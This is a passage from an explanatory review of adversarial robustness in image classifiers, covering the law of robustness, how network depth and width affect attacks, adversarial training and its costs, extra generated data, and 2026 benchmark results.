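| 50,000 | 55 |
| 1 million | 12 |
| 10 million | 4 |
| 154 million | 1 |

The proof is a counting argument. Suppose coin tosses decide whether each label is +1 or −1, and someone chooses one smooth function before seeing the data. In many dimensions, a smooth function has nearly the same output for almost all inputs because of a property called isoperimetry, so it can't often be near +1 and also often be near −1. If its Lipschitz constant is L, its chance of fitting all n labels is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A network design with p parameters offers only about e^p substantially different functions. For one of them to have a reasonable chance of fitting, p must be at least about nd/L², which is the formula above in another form.

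Having enough parameters does not make a network robust. Bubeck and Sellke show that n(d + 1) parameters are enough for a smooth fit, using a function that stores every training picture with its label and places a smooth bump around each one. It is steady near the training pictures but outputs zero for any new picture far from all of them, so it would be useless as a classifier even though it satisfies the law.

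*A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) cites a less artificial case from 2023. Bombari and colleagues studied models whose hidden weights stay random while only the last layer is trained, and found that in their setting these models remained fragile at every size.

The right value of d for real data is also unclear. Neighbouring pixels are closely related, so pictures vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixel values. For handwritten digits, Bubeck and Sellke suggest an effective dimension between 15 and 150 instead of 784. The network would then need 1 million to 10 million parameters, which is closer to the sizes at which researchers had trained robust digit readers. The 154 million for CIFAR-10 may be much too high for the same reason. By similar reasoning, they estimate that ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million larger images, would need 10 billion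 to 100 billion parameters, but they call this discussion "highly speculative".

The law has other limits. It measures changes by straight-line distance, while much of the research on attacks limits the change to each pixel separately. The law may not apply to a network whose training stops before it memorises noise. The Lipschitz constant also describes only the most sensitive place in the input space, so a high value doesn't show that typical pictures are easy to attack. *Does Order Matter* (2026) has begun to study how the law relates to robust accuracy on new pictures, which is still an open problem.

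Several theorems extend the law to other kinds of data. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) removes the assumption that smooth functions are nearly constant. Without it, the bound loses the factor d and guarantees only that a smooth fit needs about n parameters. Peter keeps the factor under a weaker form of the assumption, which allows data with more extreme values, provided the network is not too large for the number of examples.

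### Does the law favour deep networks?

For a network with D layers, one version of Bubeck and Sellke's formula gives a minimum Lipschitz constant of √(nd / (Dp)). For a 50-layer network, this is about seven times lower than the basic formula gives for the same number of parameters. The theorem therefore rules out less for deeper networks, but it doesn't show that any of them reaches the lower minimum, so it isn't enough to conclude that parameters are better used for depth than for width.

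Bubeck and Sellke found that they could replace D with the logarithm of the largest allowed product of layer norms. If training keeps that product moderate, the advantage of depth almost disappears. A deep network could benefit fully only if it had an enormous product of norms but low true sensitivity. The random networks that Dirksen and colleagues studied have both properties, but they haven't been trained to fit any data. Bubeck and Sellke knew of no network that fits noisy labels and benefits from depth in this way.

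An extra layer does make a difference if the weights can be extremely large. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proved that the law holds for networks with one hidden layer however large their weights are, up to a logarithmic factor. Each ReLU unit bends the function along its own flat boundary, and bends along different boundaries can't cancel out, so large weights that affect the function also make it highly sensitive to changes in the input.

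This protection fails with one more layer. Bubeck and Sellke constructed a three-layer network that evades the law by using a single adjustable number to choose from a list of ready-made functions. For inputs with d values, the list has 2^(2^d) entries, which exceeds 10^300 when d is 10. The network also relies on a custom replacement for ReLU that they could not write down explicitly. They left the role of depth in networks with ordinary weights as an open question. The 2026 extensions don't answer it, since Shmalo's main theorem covers a single hidden layer and Peter's is stated in terms of the number of parameters, regardless of the number of layers.

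## What happens when deeper and larger networks are attacked?

Results differ between networks trained in the ordinary way and those given adversarial training, so this section treats the two separately. Depth is also hard to test on its own, because an extra layer adds parameters unless the designer makes other layers narrower, which changes the width. Other differences between the networks may therefore explain part of any result.

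### Deep networks against simpler models

*Security Matters* (2018), a survey of the field, described it as widely accepted that shallow models are more vulnerable than deep ones. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, had compared a deep network with four simpler kinds of model on handwritten digits:

- Logistic regression adds up weighted pixel values, much like the linear classifier described earlier.
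- A linear support vector machine also uses weighted sums, but training places the boundary between classes as far as possible from the nearest examples.
- A decision tree sorts images through a series of yes-or-no tests on individual pixels.
- Nearest neighbours gives an image the most common label among the training images closest to it.

Papernot and colleagues built adversarial images against one model, then tried them on the others. The decision tree did worst, misclassifying between 47% and 89% of the images, depending on which model they were built for. The deep network, which had six hidden layers, did best, misclassifying between 1% and 38%. The support vector machine misclassified 91% of the images built against logistic regression. A majority vote of all five models still misclassified up to 44% of the images.

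These figures mostly describe transferred attacks, which an attacker builds on one model and uses on another, so they don't show that the deep network resists direct attacks. In another part of the study, Papernot and colleagues tuned the attacks until each model, including the deep networks, misclassified nearly all the images built against it. When they trained five deep networks on separate parts of the data, at least 49% of the images that fooled one also fooled another. Comparing a deep network with a decision tree also doesn't isolate the effect of depth, because the two differ in almost every respect.

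Transferred attacks also worked against commercial systems. Papernot and colleagues sent 800 queries to a classifier hosted by Amazon and trained a logistic regression model to imitate its outputs. Amazon's classifier misclassified 96% of the adversarial images made using this model. A classifier hosted by Google misclassified 89% when attacked with the same method.

### Why attacks transfer

An attack carries over when two models respond to the same pixels in similar ways. The linear classifier described earlier had 3,072 weights of size 0.01, and a budget of 8/255 let an attacker move its score by 0.96. Suppose a second classifier has weights of the same size, but their signs match those of the first for only 60% of the pixel values. An attack built on the first classifier pushes the second one's score in the intended direction at 60% of the values and in the opposite direction at 40%,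 so the net change is a fifth of 0.96, or about 0.19. This is much weaker than a direct attack but about 11 times as strong as typical random noise. If only half the signs matched, the pushes would cancel and the second classifier's score would not change.

In deep networks, the gradient takes the place of the weights. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reported that the gradients of two networks became less alike as the networks grew, and that fewer attacks transferred between them. Transferred attacks were also weaker than direct ones. An adversarially trained network classified 87.3% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, and 50.0% under a direct seven-step PGD attack. Its accuracy was 64.2% when the attack came from a separately trained copy, and 86.0% when it came from a copy with ordinary training. Testing the network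 only with attacks from the ordinarily trained copy could therefore make it seem almost immune.

The type of attack matters as well. *Attack-Centric Approach for Evaluating Transferability of Adversarial Samples in Machine Learning Models* (2021) points out that earlier studies, including the one by Papernot and colleagues, did not examine its effect on transfer. In *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019), wider versions of a seven-layer network resisted simple gradient attacks better than narrower ones, but were more vulnerable to the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches more thoroughly for a small harmful change. Depth stayed the same, so this is evidence only about width and parameter count.

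### Adding layers under ordinary training

elShehaby and Matrawy (2025), in *Exploring the Effect of DNN Depth on Adversarial Attacks*, compared networks with one to five hidden layers on two tasks. The first was network intrusion detection, in which a model takes 78 measurements of computer traffic and decides whether the traffic is malicious. The second was recognising handwritten digits from 784 pixel values. The one-layer network had 64 hidden units. The deepest had layers of 64, 128, 512, 128 and 64 units.

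Without an attack, all five networks detected at least 99.9% of malicious traffic and recognised between 87% and 91% of the digits. The table shows the results of attacking them using the fast gradient sign method with a budget of 0.1. For the traffic data, this budget is a tenth of each measurement's standard deviation. The parameter counts are for the intrusion detectors and follow from the layer widths.

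| Hidden layers | Parameters | Malicious traffic detected | Digits recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,100 | 70.0% | 35.3% |
| 2 | 13,500 | 53.3% | 42.5% |
| 3 | 30,000 | 28.5% | 47.9% |
| 4 | 145,000 | 32.5% | 50.1% |
| 5 | 153,000 | 0.0% | 45.1% |

The deepest intrusion detector missed every attack but still had an overall accuracy of 80%, because about 80% of the test traffic was harmless and the network labelled practically everything harmless.

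Depth and parameter count rose together, so the experiment doesn't fully separate their effects. In the last two rows, which come closest to separating them, the fifth layer added only about 6% more parameters, yet detection fell from 32.5% to zero. Going from three layers to four multiplied the parameters by almost five but changed the results little. This suggests that depth itself did some of the harm, but the comparison includes very few networks.

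elShehaby and Matrawy explain the contrast between the tasks by the number of inputs. With only 78 measurements to change, an attacker has less to work with, so a shallow detector holds up well and extra layers can make it worse. With 784 pixels, even the shallow network is already easy to fool. The first part agrees with the earlier arithmetic, in which many small changes add up. They did not test directly why extra layers should do more damage when there are fewer inputs. Their attack also changed the measurements themselves, without having to produce real traffic that would give those values.

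The digit results are weak evidence that depth helps. At a budget of 0.04 the order was different, with 76.4% for one hidden layer and 73.4% for five. The attack took a single step, and a longer search might have found more errors. The networks also recognised digits poorly before the attack. Cheng and Hu (2020), in *Architectural Resilience to Foreground-and-Background Adversarial Noise*, trained a one-hidden-layer network that recognised 97% of unaltered digits.

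Cheng and Hu tested residual networks, or ResNets, in which shortcuts carry a signal past groups of layers. They trained versions with 18, 34, 50 and 101 layers, then altered pixels at random rather than choosing changes to cause errors. Deeper versions generally recognised more of the altered digits, although the gains shrank as layers were added. Here too, the parameter count rose with depth. Deeper networks did not always do better, however. After 200 changes along the edges of the digits, the network with one hidden layer recognised 61% of the digits and the 50-layer ResNet recognised 40%.

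### Ten times wider, but still easy to fool

Mądry and colleagues also trained a narrow ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a version with layers ten times as wide. The two had the same depth, but most layers in the wide version had about 100 times as many weights. They trained each version in three ways: on unaltered images, on images attacked with the one-step fast gradient sign method, and on images attacked with PGD. The attacks had a budget of 8/255.

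| Training images | Clean accuracy, narrow | Clean accuracy, wide | Accuracy under PGD, narrow | Accuracy under PGD, wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 92.7% | 95.2% | 0.8% | 3.5% |
| One-step attacks | 87.4% | 90.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD attacks | 79.4% | 87.3% | 43.7% | 45.8% |

Mądry and colleagues summed up their results on one-step attacks as "capacity alone helps", a phrase that *Security Matters* repeated. Widening the ordinarily trained network raised its accuracy against these attacks from 27.5% to 32.7%, but the wide network still failed on more than 96% of the images under PGD. Changing the training raised the narrow network's accuracy under PGD by about 43 points, while widening the network never raised accuracy under PGD by more than 3 points.

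### Why adversarial training needs a larger network

Mądry and colleagues illustrate the need for capacity with dots of two colours on a sheet of paper, separated by a straight line. A small square around each dot represents every change the attacker may make. The line may cut through some of the squares even though it separates all the dots. A robust boundary has to bend around whole squares, and a small network may be unable to produce such a shape.

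Their smallest digit networks failed in this way. Ordinary training made them accurate, but under PGD training they gave every image the same label.

Above that minimum size, the gains were much smaller. The wide network nearly memorised the attacked CIFAR-10 training images, with a loss of 0.022 compared with 1.11 for the narrow network, but its accuracy on attacked test images was only 2.1 points higher.

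*Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) objected to the advice to increase capacity, arguing that the networks of Mądry and colleagues left much of their capacity unused and that the surplus was harmful. The first claim had some support, because Mądry and colleagues had found that the first layer of their digit network mainly learned to apply a brightness threshold, and that many of its other weights were close to zero. But unused capacity isn't necessarily harmful, so the second claim needed experiments on larger networks.

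### From 152 layers to 638

Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, adversarially trained ResNets with 152 to 638 layers on ImageNet. Increasing the depth from 152 to 338 layers raised robust accuracy by 2.4 points, while the same increase in ordinarily trained networks raised accuracy on unaltered images by only 0.5 points. Robust accuracy was still rising at 638 layers. The 638-layer adversarially trained network also classified 68.7% of unaltered images correctly, 6.1 points more than the 152-layer version.

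Xie and Yuille used the same training recipe at every depth, but they made the networks deeper by adding blocks, which also increased the parameter count. They did not compare these networks with wider ones of equal size. Their attack had a larger budget than those in most CIFAR-10 tests, at 16 brightness steps, but it was easier to withstand because it had to produce one particular wrong label, chosen at random from ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Most of the other attacks in this section succeed with any wrong label.

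A change in training again mattered more than depth. The 152-layer network reached 20.9% robust accuracy when Xie and Yuille trained it on both attacked and unaltered images, and 39.2% when they removed the unaltered ones. They traced the lower accuracy to batch normalisation, which rescaled both kinds of image using shared averages. Keeping separate averages for each kind raised robust accuracy with mixed training to 38.3%, without adding convolutional layers.

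### Wider networks are more accurate but less stable

*Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) separates robust accuracy into two parts, labelling an image correctly and keeping that label under attack. The paper measures the second part as perturbation stability, which is the share of images whose label an attack cannot change, whether the label is right or wrong.

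Their networks all had 34 layers. They used TRADES, the variant of adversarial training mentioned earlier, which in simplified form minimises

loss on the unaltered image + λ × (increase in loss under attack).

A larger λ puts more weight on stability. Developers usually chose λ on a small network, often settling on 6, and reused it for large ones. The table shows the results with λ = 6, and then the best robust accuracy when Wu and colleagues chose λ separately for each width.

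| Width factor | Clean accuracy, λ = 6 | Stability, λ = 6 | Robust accuracy, λ = 6 | Best robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.3% | 69.3% | 47.8% | 48.0% (λ = 9) |
| 5 | 84.4% | 68.3% | 54.5% | 55.6% (λ = 12) |
| 10 | 84.9% | 67.3% | 54.2% | 56.4% (λ = 18) |

With λ fixed at 6, wider networks were more accurate but less stable. The gain in accuracy outweighed the loss of stability up to a width of 5, but not between 5 and 10. The widest network outperformed the narrower ones once λ was doubled to 12, and did best at 18. Wu and colleagues also tested the method with AutoAttack and again found an improvement, from 53.1% for the published TRADES model to 54.7% for a network of the same design.

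This experiment kept depth fixed, so it doesn't test the effect of depth, and it doesn't separate the effect of width from that of parameter count. It shows that a comparison can be unfair even when every network is trained identically, because the settings that suit a small network may limit the performance of a large one.

Wu and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for the loss of stability. They prove an upper limit on a network's sensitivity around an image, which grows with the square root of width times depth. The proof assumes that training barely changes the weights, but when they measured sensitivity during training, it rose with width.

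### A smaller last stage

The networks in that study are WideResNets, which have three stages. Each stage is a series of blocks, and each block has two convolutional layers. Later stages process the image at lower resolution but have more channels, so a block in the last stage has roughly 16 times as many weights as one in the first.

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, started from the standard 34-layer version, which has five blocks in each of its three stages. They tried every combination of 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 blocks per stage, making 125 networks, and gave them all the same adversarial training on CIFAR-10. The standard arrangement ranked 45th under a 20-step PGD attack. The best network had nine blocks in the first stage, seven in the second and one in the last. It was slightly deeper than the standard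 network but had half as many parameters.

Removing blocks from either of the first two stages reduced robustness, while removing some from the last stage increased it. Removing the entire last stage, however, lowered robust accuracy by about 2 points. Narrowing the last stage helped about as much as removing some of its blocks. Among networks with about 20 million parameters, robust accuracy varied by about 6 points depending on where the blocks were, and some of these networks were more robust than others with over 80 million.

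This test is cleaner than most because all the networks were trained the same way. Total depth and parameter count still varied, but the results show that neither total is enough to predict robustness. Size still helped a little once the proportions were right. When Huang, Wang and colleagues scaled a network with a narrow last stage from 4.3 million to 68 million parameters, its robust accuracy rose from 54.1% to 55.4%. The advantage over standard proportions was also modest under AutoAttack, at 0.9 to 1.6 points for two CIFAR-10 networks of similar size, depending on the type of adversarial training.

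They attribute the improvement to lower sensitivity. When they shrank the last stage, the network's output changed less under attack. They suspect, but have not shown, that the last stage affects this sensitivity most because it is closest to the output.

### Deep and narrow on a fixed budget

Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, ran a larger search, training more than 1,200 networks. They varied the number of blocks in each stage to make 343 networks with 16 to 70 layers, and varied the widths to make another 512. Neither depth nor width alone correlated substantially with robust accuracy. As in the 2021 study, networks did best with fewer blocks and narrower layers in the last stage.

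The answer changed when the computation needed to process an image was held constant, so that a deeper network had to be narrower. The balance between depth and width was measured as the total number of blocks in the three stages, divided by that number plus the sum of the stages' width factors. Robustness rose until the blocks' share reached about 70%, then fell quickly.

Standard designs are far from that balance. A common 28-layer WideResNet has 12 blocks and width factors totalling 30, so blocks make up 29% of the combined total. For about the same computation, the rule of Huang, Lu and colleagues gives 35 blocks and width factors totalling 15. This network was more robust than a standard 70-layer one with eight times the computation and 14 times as many parameters.

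Here the researchers controlled for computation and training when they varied depth, but not for width. The result therefore supports using more layers and fewer channels for a fixed amount of computation, up to a point, but not adding layers to a network while leaving everything else unchanged.

Enlarging standard WideResNets made them only slightly more robust. Under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, a version with 36.5 million parameters had a robust accuracy of 51.7%, and one with 267 million had 52.8%. When Huang, Lu and colleagues combined their proportions with a redesigned block, a network with 19 million parameters reached 54.4%.

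### How these results fit together

Adversarial training can fail completely if a network has too little capacity to fit attacked images. Once it has enough, extra layers and channels can make its output more sensitive to small changes in the input. Whether they help depends on where they are added and how strongly training penalises instability. This is consistent with the law of robustness, under which many parameters are necessary for a smooth fit but not sufficient.

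It could also explain why Xie and Yuille kept gaining from depth while the CIFAR-10 studies found no general benefit. ImageNet has larger images and 100 times as many classes, so even a 152-layer network may have been too small for it. The studies also used different attacks and training recipes, so this explanation is only a plausible guess.

### The weakness starts in the early layers

Siddiqui and Breuel (2021), in *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, asked which layers have to change for a network to become robust. They divided trained networks of four designs into six modules each, then reset some modules to random weights and retrained them while keeping the others frozen. Within each design, depth and parameter count stayed the same, and only the training of the modules varied.

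On CIFAR-10, adversarially training only the early modules made an ordinary network much more robust, but doing the same to only the late modules did not. Conversely, when Siddiqui and Breuel retrained only the first two modules of a robust network on unaltered images, the network lost its robustness, while its clean accuracy hardly changed. In an 18-layer ResNet, most of the benefit of adversarial training came from the first seven layers.

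The pattern was less clear on ImageNet, where the middle modules also mattered. That test used a single 50-layer design, a smaller perturbation limit of 4/255 and a faster, one-step form of adversarial training.

Siddiqui and Breuel also compared the signals that attacked and unaltered images produced inside the networks. The two sets of signals already differed noticeably after the first block, and by the fourth they barely overlapped. This is compatible with Fort and Lakshminarayanan's finding that intermediate layers still mostly recognised an attacked dog as a dog, because a signal can look unusual and still resemble "dog" more than any other class.

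The early-layer result fits the stage experiments, where removing blocks from the first two stages reduced robustness. Stacking more layers on an ordinarily trained network is unlikely to make it robust, because if later layers could correct the early layers' errors, adversarial training of those later layers should have made them do so.

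## How does training on attacks work, and what does it cost?

In the experiments above, adversarial training improved robust accuracy more than any change in a network's size or shape did. But it takes extra computation and data, usually lowers clean accuracy, and protects mainly against the kind of input change used in training.

### The objective

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that keep the loss L small on average, over images x with correct labels y. Adversarial training lets an attacker alter every image before the network receives it. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry and colleagues wrote this goal as

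min_θ average_(x, y) [ max_(δ in S) L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where S is the set of all changes within the budget. The part in brackets is the attacker's task, which is to find the change δ that raises the loss most. The developer's task is to choose weights that keep even this worst loss small. Objectives of this form go back to the statistician Abraham Wald, who worked on them around 1940.

Training against a list of known attacks protects, at best, against the attacks on the list. With this objective instead, if the worst loss on an image is small enough, no change in S can make the network mislabel it, whichever attack produces that change. In practice the protection is weaker, because nobody can calculate the exact worst loss for a large network, and a small loss on the training images doesn't ensure a small loss on new ones.

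### One training step

The usual attack during training is PGD. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used a common recipe for CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255 and ten attack steps of 2/255. For each batch of images, the procedure is:

1. Add a random change within the budget to every pixel value.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values, and move each value by 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss.
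3. Project the result back into the budget, by returning any value that has moved more than 8/255 from the original to that limit.
4. Repeat the previous two steps until the attack has taken ten steps.
5. Hold the attacked images fixed, calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and adjust the weights to lower the loss.

For example, a pixel value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. If the random start puts it at 125 and the attack pushes it upwards, it moves to 127, then 129, and the projection returns it to 128. After the weights change, the old attacks are out of date, so the search starts again for the next batch.

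Each weight update treats the attack as fixed, although changing the weights also changes which attack is worst. Danskin's theorem justifies this. At the worst attack, small adjustments within the budget can't noticeably raise the loss, so the developer can ignore them when calculating the gradient. The theorem assumes a smooth loss and an exact maximum. The loss of a ReLU network has bends and PGD finds only an approximate maximum, so Mądry and colleagues relied on experiments, in which the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training.

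They also checked whether PGD finds changes close to the most harmful one. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of several test images. The runs ended at many different changes, but the losses were almost the same. One run is therefore usually about as good as many, which makes the method practical. A rare and much more harmful change could still exist. Their conjecture that PGD is close to the best possible attack also covers only attacks that use gradients.

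### Nine times the computation

Training compute can be measured in forward passes. In a forward pass, a network computes its output for one image. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that ordinary training takes about three forward passes' worth of compute per image, one for the output and two for the gradient with respect to the weights.

Each attack step needs a forward pass and a gradient with respect to the pixels only, which takes about as much compute as another forward pass, so ten steps take 20 passes. The recipe also uses TRADES, which compares the network's outputs for the unaltered and attacked versions of an image. This adds one pass before the attack, two to compute the loss, and four for the weight gradient, since there are two versions of every image. The total is 27 passes, nine times as many as ordinary training. By the same count, the seven-step training that Mądry and colleagues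 used on CIFAR-10, without TRADES, takes 17 passes, almost six times as many.

Training with a single attack step would take much less computation, but it can fail badly. The networks that Mądry and colleagues trained on one-step attacks had a robust accuracy of 0% under PGD. *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies this failure, known as catastrophic overfitting. The network learns to resist the training attack specifically, and its resistance to other attacks collapses after a few passes through the data.

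To find the cause, they sorted each batch by the network's confidence, then doubled the budget for one group at a time. The network tolerated larger changes to images it classified confidently, but larger changes to low-confidence images, most of which it already misclassified, were more likely to set off the collapse. The remedy sets each image's budget by confidence, from 4/255 for the lowest to 12/255 for the highest, and adjusts the labels of misclassified images.

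An 18-layer ResNet trained this way reached 60.4% accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack and still had 59.7% at the end of training. According to Zhao and colleagues, this training takes about a tenth of the computation that multi-step methods need. The best multi-step model in their comparison reached 56.4% under PGD but only 49.5% under AutoAttack, so these PGD figures are not comparable with the AutoAttack results below.

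### Why robust training needs more examples

Adversarial training can succeed on the training images and still fail on new ones. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, trained a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 until it fitted the training set even under attack. It classified about 87% of unaltered test images correctly but only 47% of attacked ones, so most of its errors on attacked images were due to the attack.

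Schmidt and colleagues explain this using made-up data with two classes, labelled +1 and −1. The typical example of class +1 is a list θ of d values, each about 1 in size, and that of class −1 is −θ. Each example is the typical one for its class plus random noise from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. They let σ grow in proportion to d^(1/4), the most noise at which a single example is enough to learn an accurate classifier.

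To build that classifier, use the example itself as the list of weights, reversing all the signs if it belongs to class −1. Suppose d is 10,000 and σ is 5. A new example of class +1 then scores about 10,000, give or take 2,600, so errors are very rare. But the weights consist mostly of noise, with an average size of about 4 instead of 1. An attacker who may change every value by 0.25 can lower the score by

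0.25 × 10,000 × 4.07 ≈ 10,200,

and about half of the examples get the wrong label. Averaging four examples halves the noise in the weights. The same attack then lowers the score by only 5,400 or so, and nearly every example keeps its label.

Averaging n examples reduces the noise in the weights to σ/√n. The attack succeeds when ε × σ/√n is around 1 or more, so the classifier needs roughly ε²σ² examples to resist it. Because σ² grows as √d, the number of examples does too. If inputs have 100 times as many values, the classifier needs ten times as many examples to resist the attack, but one example is still enough for good accuracy on clean inputs.

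A better learning method would not avoid this. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no method can do much better under attack than guessing if it has fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples. The attack in their proof makes the same change to every example in a class, so the attacker doesn't need to know which classifier the defender has learned.

However, the number of extra training examples needed depends on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues also studied examples whose values are all +1 or −1, like the pixels of a black-and-white drawing. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to resist attacks. A classifier that first rounds every value to +1 or −1 needs no more than usual, because the rounding removes small changes. This may be why researchers built robust digit recognisers early, since the digit network of Mądry and colleagues had learned a similar threshold.

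### Extra images without labels

Labelling images is expensive, but much of the extra data may not need labels. A robust network must give the same answer for an image and for slightly altered versions of it, which can be checked without knowing the right answer. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) proved that unlabelled data can supply the extra examples for the made-up data of Schmidt and colleagues. Training needs only enough labelled examples for fair accuracy on unaltered data. The rest can be unlabelled, and the total number of examples rises only by a constant factor compared with labelling everything.

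The method is called self-training. A first classifier, trained on the labelled examples, guesses labels for the others, and a second one learns from all the guesses. This can work even when many guesses are wrong. If two-thirds are right, each wrong guess cancels a right one in the average, which leaves a third of the signal, still in the right direction. The noise averages out as the number of examples grows.

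For CIFAR-10, Carmon and colleagues took 500,000 unlabelled images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection CIFAR-10 was drawn from. They labelled these with an ordinarily trained network, then adversarially trained a new network on them and the 50,000 original images. The table gives each model's accuracy at 8/255 under the most successful attack in their comparison.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
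|---|---|---|
| PGD training, original images (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES, original images | 84.9% | 55.4% |
| TRADES, with 500,000 extra images | 89.7% | 62.5% |
| Ordinary training, with 500,000 extra images | 96.4% | 0% |

The last row separates the effect of extra data from the effect of adversarial training. The additional images gave the ordinarily trained network the best clean accuracy in the table but no robustness. The same images improved both clean accuracy and robustness when combined with adversarial training.

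Carmon and colleagues added 531,000 photographs of house numbers, with their labels removed, to the training data, and robust accuracy rose by 4 to 10 points. Restoring the true labels added at most one more point, so the missing labels made little difference. Irrelevant images are a bigger problem. In the theoretical model, if only a tenth of the unlabelled examples are relevant, ten times as many relevant ones are needed.

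### Extra images from a generator

Suitable unlabelled photographs are not always available, so researchers turned to diffusion models, which produce an image by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) used one trained only on CIFAR-10. With 50 million generated images, a 70-layer WideResNet reached a clean accuracy of 93.25% and a robust accuracy of 70.69% under AutoAttack, compared with 88.74% and 66.11% for the best earlier model without outside data.

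The table below shows the effect of the extra images on a smaller, 28-layer network. Training length was the same in every row, so with extra images the network processed the same total number of images but repeated each one less often.

| Generated images | Robust accuracy at best point in training | Robust accuracy at end of training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4% | 45.3% |
| 100,000 | 58.9% | 53.4% |
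| 500,000 | 62.8% | 62.8% |
| 1 million | 63.4% | 63.5% |
| 50 million | 64.5% | 64.5% |

Without generated images, robust accuracy peaked early and then fell by 9 points as the network memorised its attacked training images. Adding half a million generated images prevented this decline. More images helped little further at this network size and training length, but they made longer training worthwhile. With 20 million images, Wang and colleagues raised robust accuracy from 63.8% to 67.3% by training six times as long.

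The quality of the generated images mattered as well as their number. Stopping the generator after five steps instead of 20 made its images much less realistic and reduced robust accuracy from 63.4% to 57.8%. Common ways of varying the training pictures, such as blanking out a patch or pasting in part of another image, did not improve robustness further once a million generated images were available.

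### A predicted ceiling near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues asked how far this approach could go. They trained more than 200 combinations of network and data set, with 6 million to 316 million parameters and 5 million to 100 million generated images of varying quality. They then fitted a formula, called a scaling law, to the results:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

L is the test loss, which combines performance on attacked and unaltered images, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training images. The other letters are constants estimated from the results, and B and E depend on image quality. Enlarging the network shrinks the first term and adding images shrinks the second, but neither affects E, so some loss remains however large the network and training set become.

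The formula implied that the 70-layer model of Wang and colleagues, with 267 million parameters, was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. A network with 79 million parameters, trained on more images with the same amount of computation, reached a robust accuracy of 71.6%. With more computation and 500 million images, a 94-layer network reached a robust accuracy of 73.7% and a clean accuracy of 93.7%. When the generated images are good, it is best to increase the size of the network and the amount of data at about the same rate.

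On the fitted curve, robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with unlimited computation and perfect generated images. Getting close to that level would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. This is a long extrapolation, since the best networks in the study used only a little over 10^21 operations. It also assumes current methods, and a better training algorithm or network design would have a different curve.

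Part of the ceiling may come from the test. Under AutoAttack, the best model misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Bartoldson and colleagues showed the attacked versions of these images to three people and to GPT-4, an OpenAI model that can interpret pictures. They counted an image as valid if at least two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By that rule, 727 images were invalid, because the attack had made the object unrecognisable or turned it into something else. For 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the network.

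If the people had correctly labelled all 7,371 attacked images that the network got right, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would have been about 90%. This matches the predicted ceiling, but it is weak evidence of a common cause, because the people didn't see those images and all three belonged to the research team. If the 727 invalid images were the only ones that no network could classify correctly, the ceiling would be nearer 93%. The study does support Fort's objection that some changes within 8/255 alter what people see. Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%, so they explain less than a third of its errors on attacked images.

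### Robust accuracy in 2026, and its price

In July 2026, Bunzel compared the 186 defended models in RobustBench with ordinarily trained networks of the same design or, for about half of the models, a similar one. The table gives the most robust model on each test and the average loss of clean accuracy across all the models, relative to the ordinary networks. The last column includes only models compared with a network of the same design.

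| Test | Clean accuracy, best model | Robust accuracy, best model | Mean loss of clean accuracy | Mean loss, exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel value | 93.6% | 75.3% | 7.6 points | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, straight-line distance 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 3.5 points | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel value | 75.1% | 44.8% | 17.5 points | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel value | 78.8% | 62.1% | 8.5 points | 8.5 points |

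The ImageNet test uses half the usual CIFAR-10 budget, so its 62% is not directly comparable with the 75% in the first row. All four leading models use MeanSparse, which adjusts a network after adversarial training. The ranking included no models newer than 2024.

With a 7.6-point loss in accuracy, the defended CIFAR-10 models misclassified 12.5% of unaltered images on average, about three times the error rate of a typical matched network. The accuracy loss has shrunk over time, though. Defended ImageNet models published in 2020 had a mean clean accuracy of 60.3%, compared with 77.4% for those published in 2024. Bunzel took the ordinary models' figures from published sources with varying training recipes, so the accuracy gaps between defended and ordinary models may not be due to adversarial training alone.

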